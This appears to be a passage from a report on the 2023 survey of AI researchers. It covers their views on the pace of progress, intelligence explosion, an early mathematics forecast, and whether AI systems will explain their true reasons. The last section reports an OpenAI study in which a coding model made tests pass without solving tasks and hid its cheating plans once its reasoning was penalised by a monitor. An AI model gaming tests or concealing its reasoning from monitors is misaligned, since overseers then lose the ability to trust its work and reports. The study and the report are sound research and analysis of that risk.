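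An answer of "equally valuable" is also stronger support than it sounds, because a researcher who thinks this problem is as worthwhile as the average problem in AI should want it to get at least average attention. Including those who gave this answer, 70% of respondents thought the problem at least as valuable to work on as other problems. If it was getting less than average attention in 2023, their answers would favour moving some effort towards it. This reading is generous, since respondents may not have been thinking about how much work was already under way.

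The even split on Russell's problem is compatible with the broad support for safety research, because his problem is only one part of what the survey called safety. The questions on safety priority and on the importance of Russell's problem also probably went to different halves of the sample, since together they got 2,651 answers, almost exactly the number of people who finished the survey. If so, the data can't show whether the people who wanted more safety research also considered Russell's problem important.

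### Faster or slower?

Wanting more safety research doesn't have to mean wanting slower progress in AI. Grace's team asked another subset of respondents what rate of global progress over the next five years would make them feel most optimistic about humanity's future. AI Impacts gives the 675 answers:

| Preferred rate of progress | Share |
|---|---|
| Much faster | 15.6% |
| Somewhat faster | 22.8% |
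| Current speed | 26.9% |
| Somewhat slower | 29.9% |
| Much slower | 4.8% |

In total, 38% preferred faster progress and 35% preferred slower progress, a gap that could be due to chance. "Current speed" again meant the speed in October 2023, so someone who was happy with it then might find a later pace too fast.

Respondents had to assume that any change in speed would affect all projects equally. This removes one of the main objections to slowing down, that cautious developers would fall behind reckless ones. The 35% who favored slowing down therefore may not support a slowdown by one company or country alone.

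The survey by O'Donovan and colleagues found more opposition to speed, but it worded the question differently. Tech Brew (2025) reported that four in ten researchers said AI shouldn't be developed as quickly as possible, while 29% favoured pushing ahead. Researchers could reject "as quickly as possible" and still be content with the current pace, or even want a somewhat faster one, so these figures don't show that they had turned against fast progress since 2023.

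There are stronger signs of a change in 2026. In November, Sandle (2026) reported in *AI researchers sound alarm over self-improving systems and catastrophic risk* that more than half of the AI researchers in a new survey favoured slowing or stopping development of the most advanced systems, compared with the 35% who preferred slower progress in 2023.

But the two figures aren't directly comparable, because the 2023 question was about AI progress in general and didn't offer stopping as an answer. A researcher could want AI for medicine or weather forecasting to improve quickly and also want companies to pause their most powerful models. We can't tell how much of the difference reflects a real change of mind without knowing who took part in the new survey and exactly what it asked.

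Employees of frontier AI companies have also become more open about wanting a way to slow down. In July 2026, 1,171 of them, including OpenAI's chief scientist, Jakub Pachocki, signed *Pacing the Frontier*. They asked the US government to support an international effort to develop the technical and governance tools needed to control the pace of automated AI development.

The signatories want the option of slowing down but don't call for using it now. Because this is a petition, it doesn't show how many of their colleagues disagree. But some signatories are engineers who don't publish, a group the ESPAI mostly missed.

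The signatories say competition discourages any single company or country from slowing down alone, an obstacle that respondents to the 2023 question were asked to ignore. They worry most that AI companies could be close to automating AI research, and that progress might then become too fast for people to understand or control the results.

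## Did they expect an intelligence explosion, and AI that can explain its decisions?

Grace's team has asked about runaway progress, usually called an intelligence explosion, since 2016. Respondents read a short argument that if AI systems did nearly all research and development, improvements in AI would speed up technological progress, including progress in AI itself. Improved systems would then help build better ones, and this loop could make technological progress more than ten times as fast in less than five years.

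Whether AI that speeds up AI research leads to an intelligence explosion depends on how quickly the remaining problems get harder. Suppose each new generation of AI doubles the speed of research, and the first takes 12 months to develop. If every generation needs the same amount of work, the next three take six months, three months and six weeks, so research is 16 times as fast after less than two years. But if each generation needs three times as much work as the one before, the four generations take 12, 18, 27 and about 40 months, and the same speed-up takes about eight years. Progress could be slower still, because experiments and chip factories involve delays that better software can't entirely remove.

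### What respondents expected after HLMI

Three separate groups of about 300 people each answered one question about an intelligence explosion. One group of 299 rated how likely the argument for it is to be broadly correct. According to AI Impacts, 9% said "quite likely" (81–100%), 20% "likely" (61–80%), 24% "about even chance" (41–60%), 24% "unlikely" (21–40%) and 23% "quite unlikely" (0–20%). The median answer was "about even chance", but more people thought the argument was probably wrong (47%) than probably right (29%).

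Grace and colleagues reversed the percentages in the journal paper's appendix chart, labeling "quite likely" as 0–20% and "quite unlikely" as 81–100%. They note in the caption that a majority chose "about even" or higher. That's true (53%), but 71% chose "about even" or lower.

The other two groups had to assume that HLMI will exist, and gave probabilities for what would follow. Their median answers were:

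| Outcome | Within 2 years of HLMI | Within 30 years of HLMI |
|---|---|---|
| Technology improves dramatically faster (for example, ten times as fast) | 20% | 80% |
| Machines are vastly better than humans at all professions | 10% | 60% |

The typical respondent thought both outcomes were possible but unlikely soon after HLMI, and more likely than not within thirty years of it. That is different from expecting an intelligence explosion, because the 80% includes gradual acceleration. If the pace of progress rose by 8% a year, it would be ten times as fast after thirty years without any sudden jump. The figures for vastly better machines also include machines that are no more capable than HLMI but vastly cheaper, since the question allowed either.

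The 20% is consistent with the even chance that the first group gave the argument. The argument allows almost five years for the speed-up, not two, counted from when AI does nearly all research, which could happen before HLMI. Someone who expects most of the acceleration to come before HLMI could accept the argument and still think a further tenfold increase afterwards is unlikely.

Researchers' expectations of what would follow HLMI have apparently changed little. The preprint by Grace and colleagues gives the same medians for 2016, 2022 and 2023, except that the 60% was 50% in 2016. But respondents came to expect HLMI itself sooner, giving it an even chance by 2060 in the 2022 survey and by 2047 in the 2023 survey.

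### Is AI research already accelerating?

Nobody can check these predictions until HLMI exists. But AI companies now use AI in their own research, and two publications from November 2026 give some idea of whether progress is speeding up.

In one of them, *Perplexity and Intelligence* (2026), Pachocki released OpenAI's record of how well its models predict text they haven't seen. The measure covers only pretraining, the first stage of training, in which a model learns to predict a very large body of text. Called log-perplexity or loss, it is the average of −log *p*, where *p* is the probability the model gave to the piece of text that came next. Lower scores are better. With natural logarithms, a model that always gave the right continuation a 50% chance would score 0.69.

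According to overfeed.news' *OpenAI publishes Perplexity and Intelligence post* (2026), GPT-3.5 scored about 0.99, GPT-4 scored about 0.91, and a model that scored about 0.76 started producing groundbreaking results in mathematics. Pachocki thinks an "avalanche" of fundamental advances in pretraining is conceivable as soon as 2027.

The other publication, *Interpreting a recent acceleration in pretraining loss* (Cotra, Denain and Cunningham, 2026), is an analysis of these figures by METR, a group that evaluates AI systems. It reports that loss fell by about 0.022 a year until February 2026 and by about 0.156 a year after that, 7.1 times as fast.

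This looks like what the feedback argument predicts, but there is a more ordinary explanation. In *gw's Shortform*, gw (2026) argues that OpenAI had failed to scale up pretraining for two years, then solved the problem and applied two years of human research all at once, with plenty of computing power available. The record fits this explanation fairly well, since pretraining had barely improved between GPT-4 and GPT-5.2, almost three years later, as Mowshowitz (2026) points out in *OpenAI Shares Perplexity As Measure of Intelligence*. He also mentions a worry that the curve's shape is an artefact of measurement, which he doubts, but OpenAI admits that it tested the models on only a small amount of text.

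Loss also leaves out much of what makes a model useful. Kaplan (2026), Anthropic's chief science officer, notes in *Measuring model capabilities for pacing the frontier* that loss doesn't depend on reinforcement learning, the later stage in which models learn skills such as solving science problems and writing code. Lorica (2026) reports in *The Case Against a Single AI Speed Limit* that OpenAI's GPT-4o and o3 had roughly the same loss but capability scores of 127 and 149.

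Broader measures of capability give a less dramatic picture:

- Two capability indices don't show the break in trend that OpenAI's loss figures do. METR's tentative explanation is that models differ in how well they use additional output, according to Techkoll's *METR föreslår förklaring till glappet mellan Open AI:s perplexitet och kapacitetsmåtten* (2026).
- Epoch AI's *Have AI capabilities accelerated* dates a speed-up to around the arrival of reasoning models, which write out intermediate steps before they answer. One of its four metrics shows no acceleration at all.
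- OpenAI's and Anthropic's models each sped up about twofold, but at different times, OpenAI's in 2024 and Anthropic's in late 2025. nostalgebraist, in *nostalgebraist's Shortform* (a thread begun in 2024), suspects that Anthropic simply got the benefits of large-scale reinforcement learning later, which wouldn't require AI to be speeding up AI research.

OpenAI reported that its agents completed 46% of tasks lasting two to four hours on their own in October 2026, up from 23% in March, according to Huxiu's *OpenAI首席科学家称深度学习研究或于2027年前后出现「雪崩式」加速* (2026). This is some direct evidence that AI can do more of the work, which is relevant to the argument's premise that AI could do nearly all research.

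But respondents were predicting the pace of technology in general after HLMI, which doesn't exist yet, so neither Pachocki's figures nor METR's analysis tests their predictions. A sevenfold change in how fast one company's prediction errors fall is also not a sevenfold speed-up in technology.

### A mathematics forecast that already looks too late

Some of the survey's other forecasts are easier to check because they don't depend on HLMI. One group estimated when AI could solve one of a list of long-standing unsolved problems in mathematics, such as the Millennium Prize problems, "without more input from humans". The combined forecast reached a 50% chance in 2050, 27 years after the survey. That was the latest date for any of the survey's 39 tasks.

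In November 2026, three years after the survey, mathematicians at Anthropic working with Claude proved the Riemann hypothesis, one of the Millennium Prize problems. Huxiu reports that the proof runs to about 17 million lines of Lean, a language for writing proofs that computers can check. Because mathematicians worked with the AI, the proof doesn't clearly meet the condition about human input.

An earlier result comes closer on that point. In May, an internal OpenAI model disproved Paul Erdős's 1946 conjecture about how many pairs of points in a plane can be exactly one unit apart, as The Decoder reported in *OpenAI shifts the boundary of automated reasoning...* (2026). Nine outside mathematicians checked the finished proof, but they didn't help find it. The conjecture isn't a Millennium Prize problem, so whether it counts depends on how famous a "long-standing" problem has to be.

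A strict judge could therefore say that neither result meets every part of the description. But 2050 would still be hard to defend as the even-odds date, because the task only had to be "feasible", meaning that one of the best-resourced labs could achieve it in less than a year if it chose to. Labs that can produce these two proofs are at least very close to that.

One early success doesn't prove that a probabilistic forecast was unreasonable, since a forecast of even odds by 2050 can leave some chance of success by 2026. But this forecast gave most of its weight to later dates, so the result counts heavily against it. Respondents had also placed this task three years after HLMI. That order could be consistent, because machines could beat humans at every task and still fail at problems that no human has solved. But it suggests that respondents saw famous open problems as a final test for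 AI, and AI passed much of that test while it was still far from HLMI.

The forecasting error is a reason to distrust the survey's dates, at least for mathematics, but it doesn't show that the risk estimates were too low. The general extinction question had no deadline, so a respondent who expected dangerous AI in 2030 and one who expected it in 2070 could both have answered 5%. Faster progress leaves less time for safety research, so some respondents might raise their estimates. Others might think that AI good enough to prove theorems will also help make AI safe.

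### Will users know an AI's true reasons in 2028?

People could supervise a fast-moving AI more easily if they knew why it did things. Grace's team asked 912 respondents whether users of typical state-of-the-art AI systems in 2028 will be able to know the systems' true reasons for making a particular choice.

| Chance that users will be able to know | Share of respondents |
|---|---|
| Very unlikely (below 10%) | 26% |
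| Unlikely (10–40%) | 35% |
| Even odds (40–60%) | 20% |
| Likely (60–90%) | 15% |
| Very likely (above 90%) | 5% |

So 61% thought it unlikely or very unlikely, and only 20% gave it better than even odds. The AI Impacts wiki gives the "very unlikely" share as 5%, which must be a misprint, because its figures then add up to only 80%. With the journal's 26%, they add up to 101%, which rounding explains.

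In the survey, an AI gives the "true reasons" for its decisions if it "correctly explains its internal decision-making process in a way humans can understand". An AI can make a good decision and explain it convincingly without meeting this definition. Suppose a bank's AI rejects a loan application because of the applicant's postcode, but says the applicant's income is too low. Even if the income really is low and the applicant would have defaulted, the explanation is false. If the AI said it had used the postcode, it would be giving its true reason, even if the decision was unfair. A complete record of every calculation inside the system would be accurate but wouldn't count, because no one could understand it.

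Respondents were more hopeful about 2043. The median answer was an even chance that people will be able to trust at least some state-of-the-art systems to explain their actions accurately. The difference could come from the fifteen extra years of research, or from the wording, since one trustworthy system would be enough in 2043 while the 2028 question was about typical systems.

Respondents rated how likely it was that some AI systems would have each of eleven traits in 2043, including the ability to explain their decisions accurately. Each trait received between 649 and 667 answers. Most respondents thought it likely or very likely that some systems will find unexpected ways to achieve goals (82%), talk like a human expert on most topics (81%) and frequently behave in ways that surprise humans (69%). Taking actions to attain power was the only trait with a median below even odds.

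Grace and colleagues call this trait arguably the most sinister, because it is central to a prominent argument that AI could cause an extinction-level outcome. The low rating is mildly reassuring, particularly as one power-seeking system would have been enough for the trait to count as present. But "below even odds" can still mean a substantial chance, and respondents disagreed widely. The rating is compatible with the median estimate of a 10% chance that loss of control would lead to an extinction-level outcome, because that question had no deadline and most people who answered 10% presumably didn't expect the outcome either.

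### Can people trust what AI writes about its reasoning?

In 2026, many models write out their reasoning before they answer, and this looks like an explanation. Researchers call the reasoning faithful if it reflects what actually led to the answer, but a model can write a sensible argument that leaves out the deciding factor.

Baker, Huizinga and colleagues at OpenAI described a clear case of this in *Monitoring Reasoning Models for Misbehavior and the Risks of Promoting Obfuscation* (2025). A model being trained on coding tasks sometimes cheated, for example by getting the tests to pass without solving the problem, and it often wrote its plan to do so in its reasoning. The researchers had a second model read this reasoning, and they penalised plans to cheat. When the penalty was strong, the model kept cheating but no longer wrote about it. They therefore recommend against putting strong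 pressure of this kind on models' reasoning.

Written reasoning hasn't become reliably easier to check since then. Huxiu reports that some of the written reasoning of OpenAI's Astra has become harder to monitor.

So far, this supports the 61% who were pessimistic about 2028. A single training experiment can't show how often typical systems hide their reasons, and companies still have more than a year to improve. But the survey's standard was that users can know the true reasons for an AI's decisions, so they need a way to tell a faithful explanation from one that only sounds right. In OpenAI's experiment, someone who read only the model's reasoning would have seen fewer plans to cheat and could easily have concluded that the training had worked.
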